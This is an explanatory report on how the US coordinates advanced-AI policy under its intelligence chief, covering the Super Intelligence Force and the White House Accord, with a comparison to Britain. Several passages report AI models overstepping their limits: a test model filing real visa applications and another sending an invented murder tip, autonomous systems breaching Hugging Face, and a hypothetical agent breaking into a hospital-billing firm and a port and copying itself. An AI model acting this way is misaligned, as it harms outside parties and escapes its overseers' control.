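# Intelligence agencies and the coordination of national policy on advanced AI

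## What intelligence agencies do and who else makes AI policy

Intelligence agencies are government organisations that gather and interpret information, much of it secret, about foreign powers and other threats. Their work now includes advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of a given time (often called "frontier models"). Governments want to know how advanced their rivals' AI is, what malicious users could do with a new model, and whether foreign spies are stealing from the companies that build such models. But most of the power to act on this information belongs to departments that license exports, defend networks or take companies to court. Policy coordination means getting those departments to act on one plan without taking over their powers. In October 2026 the United States made its intelligence chief responsible for coordinating AI policy. This raises the questions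 of what intelligence agencies can contribute to national AI policy and what changes when the official who supplies the facts also leads the policy.

### Four kinds of intelligence work

Collection means gathering raw information from human sources, intercepted messages, satellite images and material that anyone can read or buy. An agency collects information on AI when, for example, it photographs the substations and cooling plant being built beside a Chinese data centre.

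Analysts turn such material into judgements. An analyst can use the photographs to work out roughly how much electricity the site will draw, and therefore roughly how many chips it can run. The analyst might then conclude that the owner will probably train a model equal to the best American one within a year, but with low confidence because nobody knows which chips are inside. An intelligence estimate is a judgement like this, made to inform a decision, with its likelihood and confidence stated.

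Counterintelligence is the work of detecting and stopping spying, theft and sabotage by foreign states. The FBI leads this work inside the United States. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent case involving Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. On 29 October 2026, the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive at Megaspeed was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive. Megaspeed is a Singapore data-centre company and a major Nvidia customer. The officials' conclusion is an intelligence judgement, which has a different standard of proof from a court's finding.

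The fourth kind is covert and cyber operations. In US law, covert action means activity to influence conditions abroad while hiding the government's role, and the president must first sign a written finding that it is necessary. An AI example would be corrupting the data that a hostile state uses to train a targeting system. Cyber operations can be either collection or attack, since an officer who breaks into a foreign network can use the same access to copy files or to wreck the machines.

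### The intelligence chief, the CIA and the NSA

The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) heads the intelligence community and is the president's principal adviser on intelligence matters, according to *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence* (2026), an announcement by the director's staff, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Congress created the post in 2004 in response to the failures before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Jay Clayton, a corporate lawyer who had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and then led the federal prosecutors in Manhattan, took the oath on 3 August 2026.

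The director of national intelligence (DNI) heads the intelligence community but shares authority over most of its agencies with the secretaries of the departments that house them. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026), the DNI oversees the agencies' shared budget, the National Intelligence Program, and coordinates their work.

Unlike most US intelligence agencies, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) belongs to no department. Its officers recruit human sources abroad, write analysis drawing on every kind of source and carry out most covert action. The National Security Agency (NSA) is part of the defence department. It intercepts foreign communications and protects national security systems, the government networks that carry classified and military information. Breaking into networks and defending them require similar skills, which helps explain why the NSA is so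 important in testing AI models that can hack.

### Who else holds a piece of AI policy

None of these agencies can license a chip export or fine an AI company. The bodies responsible for other parts of AI policy have quite different powers.

| Body | What it can do about AI | Where its power stops |
|---|---|---|
| White House staff | Draft presidential orders, convene departments, settle their quarrels | Cannot bind a company by their own authority |
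| National Cyber Director | Advise the president on cyber policy and align departments' cyber plans | Cannot command private networks |
| Commerce: Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Test models that companies share by agreement | Cannot block a release |
| Commerce: export-control bureau | Grant or refuse licences for chips and other controlled technology | Has no general say over use at home |
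| Treasury | Impose sanctions, lead reviews of foreign purchases of US firms, restrict some US investment in Chinese AI | Does not judge whether a model is safe |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in Homeland Security | Warn operators of power, water and hospitals; order civilian federal agencies to fix their systems | Cannot give most private firms the same order |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Demand records; sue over unfair or deceptive practices | Does not license models |
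| Congress | Pass laws, set budgets, confirm officials, issue subpoenas | Does not run policy day to day |
| AI companies | Decide what to train and release, and learn first what a model can do | Remain subject to everyone above |

White House staff led the work on AI policy at the start of President Trump's second term. His order of 23 January 2025, which the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* quotes, put the science adviser, a special adviser for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser in charge of the next steps. They were to work with the economic and domestic policy advisers, the budget director and whichever department heads they thought relevant. The order does not mention the DNI by name. The special adviser was David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom the press called the "AI czar". Khaleej Times' *Trump names national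 intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026) counts Clayton as the second holder of that informal title, which carries no legal powers of its own.

Commerce has more coercive powers, as the Megaspeed case shows. Intelligence officials could assess the company's former executive, but it was up to Commerce to decide whether to put the company on the Entity List, which it did on 23 November 2026. Americans may not ship controlled goods to foreign firms on that list without a licence. Commerce also approves exports to China. According to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe, by 11 May it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then.

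The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, works closer to the president. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Cairncross and Clayton will run a working group on the White House Accord, the voluntary commitments on internal controls and outside audit that leading AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement cited in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

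Nobody can sue a company simply for breaching the accord, but the FTC may treat a false public promise as deception. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check them against what they tell Congress and regulators. The firm also expects more congressional oversight in 2027. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November 2026, which gave them control of the committees that issue subpoenas.

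### Assess, advise, coordinate, regulate, operate

In public debate, phrases such as "in charge of AI" often cover five distinct activities. To separate them, suppose that an American company finishes a model that, given ordinary hacking tools and no human help, breaks into seven of ten well-defended practice networks.

To *assess* is to state what is true and how sure one is, without recommending what to do. Testers at the NSA and CAISI run the model against their own practice networks and report how often it breaks in. Analysts at the CIA estimate when a Chinese company will have a similar model.

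To *advise* is to recommend a choice to a person who has the power to make it. The National Cyber Director might urge the president to ask the company for a sixty-day delay so that electricity and water companies can repair the weaknesses the model exploits. Although the DNI's title is "principal adviser for intelligence matters", the DNI supplies assessments, and by long custom American intelligence officers leave policy recommendations to others.

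Coordinating means settling who does what and by when. The coordinator has to make sure that CISA warns the utilities before the company publishes its results, that the FBI knows whom to call if the model leaks, and that Commerce considers foreign sales in the same week. If Commerce delays, the coordinator can complain to the president but cannot issue the export licence.

To *regulate* is to make or enforce a binding rule under a statute. Commerce could write a rule requiring a licence before the company sends the model abroad. The FTC could sue if the company had told customers that the model was incapable of such attacks. Stopping the release at home would be harder, because no federal agency has a general power to approve models in advance. Lau and colleagues note that in November 2026 the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, was still calling for government authority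 to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

To *operate* is to use the model or to run the systems it affects. NSA officers might use it to break into a foreign ministry's network, and CISA staff might use it to find vulnerabilities in civilian government systems. The company also operates the model whenever it serves a customer.

Problems arise because the same people can do several of these things in a single week. The NSA's testers work for an agency that may want the model for itself. Clayton oversees assessment as DNI and coordinates policy as head of the Super Intelligence Force, the AI task force that Trump announced on 4 October 2026. Eastern Eye observes that the administration does not present the task force as a conventional regulator.

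Coordination can also happen within one department. The Justice Department set up its own AI task force by a memorandum of 13 October. According to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), its job is to organise criminal and civil cases involving AI, keep investigations from interfering with one another and recommend enforcement priorities. By that account, it coordinates the use of powers that federal prosecutors already had.

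### Why official documents say "super intelligence"

Both task forces take their names from a change in federal vocabulary. On 22 September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. A week later he signed Executive Order 14434, which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Agencies do not have to change older regulations or contracts.

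The order gives artificial intelligence a new name but defines it as federal statute already defines "artificial intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* prints the full text. The statutory definition, from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, which probably includes spam filters. Researchers, however, have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far outstrips human beings at almost every mental task, so readers should not take the word in an American government document as a claim that such a system exists.

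Trump also gave his science adviser sixty days, until 28 November, to propose a new definition for Congress to enact. Around that time he announced in a post that the SEC would soon make the term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) points out that a binding requirement would probably need formal rulemaking, including a cost-benefit analysis, and could face a free-speech challenge. This report uses "AI" as the ordinary term and "super intelligence" only in official names.

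### Main events, October 2024 to December 2026

- 24 October 2024: President Biden signs a memorandum on AI and national security that makes the AI Safety Institute, in Commerce, the companies' main contact for voluntary testing.
- 23 January 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14179 and has his staff begin a new AI policy.
- June 2025: Commerce renames the AI Safety Institute, which becomes CAISI.
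- July 2025: Trump releases his AI Action Plan, which, in the words of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), called for "removing onerous regulations".
- December 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which sets up secret testing of AI models' cyber capabilities.
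- July 2026: autonomous AI systems belonging to OpenAI breach Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing models.
- 3 August 2026: Clayton takes office as DNI.
- August 2026: the White House completes a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, still unpublished when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).
- 29 September 2026: AI companies sign the White House Accord, and Trump signs the renaming order.
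- 4 October 2026: Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force under Clayton.
- 15 October 2026: the task force adopts its charter, as Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported.
- 3 November 2026: Democrats win both houses of Congress.
- 5 November 2026: the Justice Department announces its own AI task force.
- 16 November 2026: Commerce issues an interim rule on Chinese developers' renting of restricted chips through overseas data centres.
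- 3 December 2026: members of Clayton's task force and the accord's signatories set dates for the first controls.

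## An intelligence chief as coordinator of AI policy

Coordination leaves each department with the powers Congress gave it, so the test is whether that department must still sign for an act to be lawful. According to Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, the Commerce Department reportedly put export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models made by the American company Anthropic, on 12 June 2026 and lifted them on 30 June. Only Commerce could sign those orders. A coordinator might have brought Commerce the NSA's test results beforehand, had the State Department warn allied governments, and set a date for a review.

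A commander gives orders that subordinates must obey, as Clayton can with ODNI's staff. The president can direct cabinet secretaries and dismiss those who refuse, so coordinators depend heavily on their access to the president. Regulation applies to people outside the government, and a company can challenge an export rule in court. A coordinator's request to the same company is not binding, so the company has nothing to challenge.

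### What the law lets the DNI direct

Two sections of the National Security Act, 50 U.S.C. 3023 and 3024, set out the DNI's job. Section 3023 establishes the post and bars the DNI from running the CIA or any other intelligence agency at the same time. It also bars the DNI from sitting within the Executive Office of the President, where presidents usually put their policy coordinators. Neither restriction stops a DNI from chairing a task force, but Congress plainly intended the DNI to be somewhat separate from the president's policy staff.

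The DNI's powers are in section 3024. The DNI draws up the budget of the National Intelligence Program and can move money from one agency to another if the White House budget director approves. Once the transfers out of a department in a single year reach $150 million, or 5 per cent of what it receives under the program, the head of that department must also agree.

The DNI also sets priorities for collection and analysis. If the president wants to know how far a Chinese laboratory has got with its next model, the DNI can make that question a higher priority for the NSA's intercepts and the CIA's sources, and can have analysts write an estimate. The DNI has a right to see national intelligence that any federal body collects, unless the president directs otherwise.

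These powers cover only intelligence work. Neither Commerce nor the FTC belongs to the intelligence community. One Treasury office does, so the DNI can ask it to look harder at who finances a Chinese chipmaker, but has no say in whether Treasury imposes sanctions. The 2004 law that created the post required the president to ensure that the DNI's powers did not "abrogate" the responsibilities of department heads. When Clayton asks Commerce for something on AI, he does so as chairman of a task force, and his influence depends on the president's support.

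### One adviser, then several contenders

David Sacks, the first "AI czar", did not run a department or need Senate confirmation, so his influence came from Trump's willingness to listen to him. He later moved to co-chairing the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts.

In June 2026 Commerce, Treasury and the National Cyber Director were contenders to lead AI policy, each with a plausible claim. Commerce had the export-control bureau and CAISI, which tests AI models. Treasury dealt with foreign investors and with banks, which are obvious targets for anyone using an AI model to hack. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, already had a legal duty to coordinate cyber policy and worked inside the White House.

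The president's own directives from that month divided the work among several offices. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409) told the budget director to look for grant money for AI tools that detect software vulnerabilities, in coordination with Cairncross and CISA. It also told the federal personnel office to expand a hiring programme for cybersecurity specialists. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security, went to fifteen officials, with the DNI listed eighth and the commerce secretary not included.

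A company in Anthropic's position could reasonably have asked who spoke for the government that year. In February, after a dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance, Trump told agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the defence secretary moved to label it a supply-chain risk. The Commerce Department's export controls followed in June. Harris and Cho report that one court permanently blocked one of the designations, while an appeals court upheld another. In September, Anthropic signed the White House Accord alongside Trump.

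### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the new body on Sunday 4 October in a social media post, which Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* quotes at length. The body would coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests. It would also handle the government's dealings with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report, adds infrastructure operators and AI companies to that list and says the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

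The post named three leaders besides Clayton: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the under secretary of defence for research and engineering and a former Uber executive; and Scott Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management and was previously a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

Early reports differed on who else belonged. The Associated Press named only those four, while Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, included Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Both reports were correct, because the group has ordinary members as well as leaders. The White House had not published the charter, but the *Wall Street Journal* and *Politico* reported from a copy that Clayton is chair, the other three are vice chairs, and a longer list of people are ordinary members. Hindustan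 Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* gives the members as Vance, Bessent, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, Wiles, her deputy Richard Walters "and more". Wiles therefore sits on a body whose report goes to her. The commerce secretary is not named, but he may still be a member because the published list is incomplete. Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, secretary of state under George W. Bush, take part from outside.

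The force's main task is a report on the risks of AI. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the report should cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of too much regulation. Under its charter, the force is to examine sectors including finance, energy, transport, agriculture and water, and to propose ways to strengthen the federal response to hacks and breaches under powers that agencies already have. It may also consider whether a new law should require AI companies to report such incidents. Officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that industry would remain the main manager of AI risk. Clayton, who used to run the SEC, pointed to the risk-management models that the SEC and the Federal Reserve use, though both have inspectors and legal powers over the firms they supervise.

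The force acted before its first meeting. On 8 October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted real visa applications through the department's public website, nineteen in August 2025 and one in May 2026. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) reports that officials processed none of them and that the model did not hack any department system. In a separate test in July, a Claude model sent an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a website in Philadelphia, where a spam filter caught it. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

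The force reacted within a day. On Friday 9 October its leaders told all AI companies to disclose such incidents promptly, repair the harm and cooperate with the authorities. This was the force's first "action", a word that Gold (2026) puts in quotation marks in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The warning described notification as a critical national security duty but set out no penalty or means of enforcement, as TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* notes, following Axios.

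Its first official meeting, on 15 October, was mostly about organisation. The members commissioned a risk study from the science and technology council, which Sacks will lead. The study covers three areas: cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". They also set up three committees, which Clayton described on CNBC the next morning. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* lists Michael as leading on reporting and response, Kupor on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson on law enforcement and responsibility. The Labor Department will receive findings on jobs. The members did not discuss new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

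Some committee heads have more relevant legal powers than others. Ferguson chairs an agency that can sue companies, so his committee has ready access to an enforcement power. Kupor's office manages the federal workforce, so he needs CISA to get a warning to a water utility.

The 120 days allowed for the report began when the force adopted its charter at that first meeting, as Gold reported, so they end on 12 February 2027. The White House says the meeting formally established the group for 120 days, which supports this date over 1 February, the result of counting from Trump's announcement. The charter reportedly allows an extension or a transfer of the work to a permanent agency.

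The White House has not published a budget for the force or an official statement of its powers. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, says that it has no statutory authority, which is consistent with everything disclosed about the charter. Congress had little part in the plan. *Politico* reported that several influential Republican senators did not know of it before the announcement, according to UA.News' *Trump announces US Super Intelligence Force*. Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative, complained to CNN that there was no durable strategy authorised by Congress. Her colleague Josh Gottheimer wondered whether the force would produce protections or publicity.

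### The Justice Department's counterpart

Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing involving AI. Two days before his first meeting, a memorandum set up the Justice Department's own task force and made it the department's main point of contact with the Super Intelligence Force. The associate attorney general and an associate deputy attorney general chair the task force on the attorney general's behalf, and the FBI and the National Security Division have seats on it. It also absorbs an AI task force that the department announced in January 2026.

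Prosecutors should notify this group, if it asks, before they open an investigation involving AI and again before they bring charges or settle. The memorandum does not seem to require the group's approval, but the National Law Review expects the extra step to slow investigations and give defence lawyers another office to argue their case to. The group will also write guidance on how prosecutors should judge a company's compliance programme, which may matter more to AI companies than anything the Super Intelligence Force has issued so far. A company that has kept good records of its incidents could then show them to prosecutors as evidence of compliance.

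The FBI has a seat, and its intelligence side is part of the intelligence community, which Clayton heads. He can therefore influence what it collects about foreign theft of AI. But the bureau's criminal cases go through the Justice Department, and he has no part in deciding whom to charge.

### The White House Accord after the signing

The accord is the other half of Clayton's portfolio. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed it. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, they promised to set up internal controls to monitor what their models can do, create internal teams to run those controls, cooperate with independent outside auditors, and have an independent committee oversee the teams. Trump called the accord morally binding.

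On 3 December, members of the task force met the signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI arm makes the Grok models. Each company agreed to hire an external auditor. Each also agreed that by 31 December 2026 it would form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a process for controls that keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. According to the White House statement reported by CNA, the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance by 31 January 2027, when their minimum internal standards are also due.

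These are the most concrete results of Clayton's chairmanship so far, but they only set dates for putting procedures in place. They don't specify how reliable a control must be, or what an auditor should do on finding that it fails. The timing is still useful, because if the board committees meet on schedule, the Super Intelligence Force will have twelve days to take account of their reviews before its own report is due.

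### A shrinking office with a larger job

Clayton took over an office that his predecessor had been cutting. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then DNI, announced a plan to reduce ODNI's staff by more than 40 per cent and its costs by more than $700 million a year. Tom Cotton, the chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, had proposed going further and legally capping the staff at 650. The office has also changed heads quickly. Gabbard resigned, Bill Pulte held the post temporarily, and the Senate confirmed Clayton in late July (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026).

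A coordinator can manage with a small staff. Following up with departments and drafting papers takes dozens of people rather than thousands, and Clayton can borrow some from the agencies represented on the force. The loss of specialist knowledge is likely to matter more. Gabbard's plan dismantled ODNI's separate centres for cyber threat intelligence and for counterproliferation and biosecurity, and moved the functions she wanted to keep into other parts of the office. Cybersecurity and biosecurity are two of the three subjects of the risk study that the force commissioned from an outside council in October, and Clayton's own office is now less able to check the result.

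ODNI has never had much reason to employ people who understand labour markets, consumer law or electricity prices. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, observes that the DNI will now lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. Clayton will depend for this expertise on departments whose proposals he is supposed to coordinate.

### Five places to put the job

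The United States could have put the coordinator somewhere else, and at various times it has.

| Design | What the leader can order directly | What the leader must get from others |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence chief (Clayton) | Intelligence collection and analysis, within limits some intelligence spending | Every regulatory, economic and law-enforcement power |
| White House security staff, under the national security adviser | Meetings, papers and deadlines | All legal powers, and usually technical knowledge of AI |
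| Special adviser (Sacks) | A handful of assistants | All legal powers, and most of the staff |
| Lead department, such as Commerce | Its own testers and export licences | Investigators, network defenders and intelligence |
| Statutory office with a Senate-confirmed head | Whatever Congress writes into the law | Usually the power to carry out operations |

The National Cyber Director is the closest example of a statutory office. Congress created the post in January 2021 and allowed it up to 75 staff. Besides advising and coordinating, the director reviews whether departments' budget requests are consistent with the national cyber strategy. This gives departments a reason to respond to the director, because a bad review reaches the budget office before their funding is settled. But the same law leaves department heads' authority unchanged and bars the director from interfering with criminal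 investigations or military operations.

The National Counterterrorism Center is a more instructive precedent for an intelligence chief who leads policy. Congress created it in 2004, in the same law that created the DNI. Its director answers to the DNI on the centre's analysis and budget, but to the president on the planning of joint counterterrorism operations, which may combine diplomats, police, soldiers and financial investigators. The planners can assign roles to departments but may not direct the resulting operations.

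Applied to AI, that model would keep the analysts who study Chinese laboratories under Clayton and have the person who drafts the government's plan report directly to Trump. In the Super Intelligence Force, both report through Clayton. The double reporting line has not made counterterrorism planning easy, though. The Project on National Security Reform, a research group that studied the counterterrorism planners in 2010, found that unclear authority hampered their dealings with departments. Reporting to the president helps planners only if departments believe the president will back the planners in a dispute.

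### A case with a 48-hour deadline

Suppose an AI company telephones the government at nine on a Saturday morning. One of its agents, a model that carries out long tasks on its own, was inside the networks of a hospital-billing firm in Ohio and a port operator in Rotterdam overnight. The company believes it has stopped the agent. By nine on Monday, the government needs to warn both victims, check whether copies are still running elsewhere, and assess whether a foreign intelligence service was involved. It also has to decide whether to ask the company to switch the model off for all its customers.

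The legal powers are the same under every design. The FBI can investigate, CISA can warn American networks, the State Department can call the Dutch government, and Commerce may be able to restrict the model's export. The designs differ in who contacts these agencies, what that person already knows, and how quickly the agencies respond.

With Clayton in charge, the government will make its fastest progress on whether a foreign state was involved. Within the hour he can have the NSA search what it has already collected for signs that one steered or watched the agent. If the NSA finds that a Chinese service had stolen the company's credentials, the whole response changes, and he is the right person to know first. But most of the evidence is in the company's logs and on the billing firm's servers. The FBI will collect it under its own rules, and the firm's lawyers may hesitate to hand over patient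 data that could reach an intelligence chief (US law restricts what he could do with it). If the company refuses to switch the model off, Clayton has to find someone with a power to use against it, or ask Trump to call the company.

The national security adviser's staff would probably handle Saturday best. They run crisis meetings regularly, and by noon they could have the deputy heads of all the relevant agencies on one secure call, with the State Department already talking to The Hague. Their weakness would begin to show by Sunday. Nobody on the call may be able to judge the company's claim that it has found every copy of the agent, and a missile test could distract the adviser. Trump also cut this staff sharply in 2025.

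A special adviser like Sacks can call the chief executive directly, and one friendly call might get the model switched off within hours. No other design offers a chance of acting that fast. But the adviser can then do little to help the billing firm and has nobody to send to Rotterdam. The adviser may also have known the chief executive for years, and other companies will wonder whether they would have been treated the same way.

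Commerce would start with better technical knowledge if CAISI had tested the model before release. CAISI's testers might be able to say by Saturday evening whether the agent could copy itself to another machine. Commerce could also threaten export controls, as it showed in June, but a ban on foreign sales would not help a hospital in Ohio. The FBI and the NSA do not work for the commerce secretary, and in a crisis they are likely to tell the White House before Commerce.

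If Congress had set up a statutory office a year earlier, that office would have a duty officer, a rehearsed plan and a phone number that every AI company knew to call. It would still ask the FBI to investigate and CISA to issue warnings, but it would save the first six hours, which officials under the other designs spend working out who is in charge. The National Cyber Director could already do much of the job in this incident because it is a matter of network security, but an incident in which a model had helped someone design a pathogen would be outside his remit.

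On balance, a permanent office or the security staff would be a better coordinator, unless the foreign question turns out to be the important one. In that case, Clayton's position is a considerable advantage. He is also trying to narrow the gap, since Michael's committee is working on a channel for companies to give the government early warning of breaches. The October incidents tested the arrangement only lightly, because nobody had to shut down a running model or clean a victim's network.

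### The case for Clayton's office

Access to secrets is the best reason to make the director of national intelligence (DNI) the coordinator of AI policy. The coordinator has to weigh how close China is to catching up, which companies foreign spies have penetrated and what a model did in classified tests. As DNI, Clayton can see all of that without asking and can demand more where the intelligence is incomplete, while an adviser like Sacks sees only what the agencies choose to share.

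The DNI's access to intelligence is a real advantage, but another coordinator could have most of it. The president can clear any official to read the same reports, and the national security adviser already reads them every morning. A DNI who only supplied intelligence could brief a separate coordinator. In a case like the Rotterdam one, the most important facts also come first from AI companies, as did the facts about the visa forms. Access to the NSA's intercepts would not have revealed those applications any sooner.

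Clayton's supporters can also point to his reach across the government. Intelligence agencies sit inside the departments of Defence, Justice, Homeland Security, State, Treasury and Energy, so a DNI routinely deals with all six and already knows how to get rival agencies to share information. However, the DNI deals with their intelligence offices, while the people who write export rules or inspect power companies work in other offices. Commerce and the FTC are outside the intelligence network altogether. Making Ferguson a vice chair connects the task force to the FTC, but that arrangement would work just as well under a different chair.

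Another argument for the DNI is rank. ODNI's announcement of Clayton's swearing-in includes a tribute that calls his job "a Cabinet post", and a person with that standing can telephone a secretary directly, while a special adviser might wait for the deputy to reply. But the president decides whether the DNI has cabinet rank, and he could give the same rank to a National Cyber Director. It also makes Clayton the equal of Bessent and Hegseth, who can take a disagreement to Trump as easily as he can.

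Some of the office's apparent strength may come from Clayton himself. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, found mostly positive opinions of him in Washington two weeks after his appointment, and one person praised him as "hyper-competent and a problem-solver". Before he became DNI, he regulated Wall Street and prosecuted criminals. This experience is good preparation for dealing with AI companies, but the next DNI may have neither background.

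## How other countries divide the work

Britain, France and China all treat advanced AI as a matter of national security, but there is no public sign that any of them has put an intelligence chief in charge of AI policy. The countries can usefully be compared by who coordinates AI policy, who assesses foreign AI, who tests models, and who oversees the agencies that do this work.

### United Kingdom

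Elected politicians run AI policy in Britain. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave his first speech since his post rose to cabinet level in October 2026, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants control of AI to be the main goal of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

In Britain, the intelligence chiefs brief ministers. *الاستخبارات البريطانية*, an article in the Saudi newspaper *Okaz* recounting a story in *The Times*, describes a cabinet meeting in October where ministers heard from the heads of MI5 (domestic security), MI6 (foreign intelligence) and GCHQ (signals intelligence, like the American NSA). The head of MI5 reportedly told them that AI was the most important thing they should be thinking about. The briefing was part of a roughly annual review of threats, and no particular attack had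 prompted it. This is a second-hand report of a private meeting, but it fits the usual British pattern, in which the agencies describe the danger and ministers decide what to do.

In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute (AISI) is responsible for testing advanced AI. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), outside the intelligence agencies. DSIT's *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* record Kyle's explanation of the name change in February 2025. He said the institute's staff were scientists, not politicians, and would not work on free speech or bias. They would study whether AI could help people build chemical or biological weapons or attack computer networks, and whether it could escape human control. AISI has more than 100 technical staff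 and publishes many of its findings, so companies and academics can dispute them.

GCHQ holds much of the secret expertise. Its public-facing arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advises companies and government bodies on defending their networks. It also publishes some assessments, including one in May 2025 on how AI would change the cyber threat by 2027, but these leave out the intercepts behind their judgements. GCHQ also uses AI itself. In May 2026 its director, Anne Keast-Butler, described a plan for a national cyber defence run partly by AI agents, which may take five years to build, according to ITPro's *UK wants an AI-powered anti-hacking system*.

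### How people and findings cross between AISI and GCHQ

The clearest link between GCHQ and AISI is Adam Beaumont, who was GCHQ's chief AI officer before he became AISI's interim director. According to his official biography, *Interim Director*, he had also led an AI research laboratory and handled major terrorist incidents. Some of AISI's policy and operations staff also come from the national security agencies. Someone with Beaumont's background knows what GCHQ would want to learn from a test and whom to call there when a result is alarming.

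AISI also has formal partnerships. According to a 2025 letter from DSIT, it works with the defence ministry's science laboratory, Dstl, to assess what advanced AI can do in sciences with both civilian and military uses. A ministerial statement on the UK Parliament website also lists the NCSC as a partner. Both documents mention the Laboratory for AI Security Research, whose members include GCHQ, the NCSC, AISI, the University of Oxford and Queen's University Belfast. The government gave it an initial £8 million, according to Civil Service World's *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research*. A GCHQ officer who has seen a foreign service tamper with a model could, for instance, give the laboratory's academics the technical problem without revealing the source.

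These documents name the partners but do not describe the terms on which AISI's testers see secret reporting, or what happens to a finding too dangerous to publish. If AISI learns that a model can break into a common brand of router, for example, GCHQ's defenders would want the router's flaw fixed, while its hackers might prefer to exploit it first.

Intelligence on foreign AI reaches ministers by another route, through the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC). Suppose that a Chinese laboratory releases a model for anyone to download, and it turns out to be very good at finding software flaws. AISI can download the model and measure this ability. GCHQ may know from intercepts whether the laboratory is holding back a stronger version, and MI6 may have a source who knows where the chips came from. Analysts in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, combine this information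 in a draft and debate it with specialists from the agencies and other departments. The JIC then agrees the final text, which gives the prime minister and senior ministers a judgement and its likelihood, and they decide on policy themselves.

The heads of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ sit on the committee with senior officials from policy departments such as the Foreign Office. The people who will use an assessment therefore help to word it, which makes it more likely to address a question that ministers are facing. It also gives those officials a chance to soften a judgement they dislike. The committee's papers on AI are secret, so outsiders can't tell how much AISI's tests influence them.

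### What the British arrangement has produced

A civilian institute's judgement can be quoted in public. On 30 November 2026 Burnham gave AISI's view on losing control of AI to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. He said the institute believes, without being certain, that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). That judgement is close to an intelligence estimate in form, and MPs could question him about it immediately. A JIC paper with the same conclusion would normally stay secret for decades.

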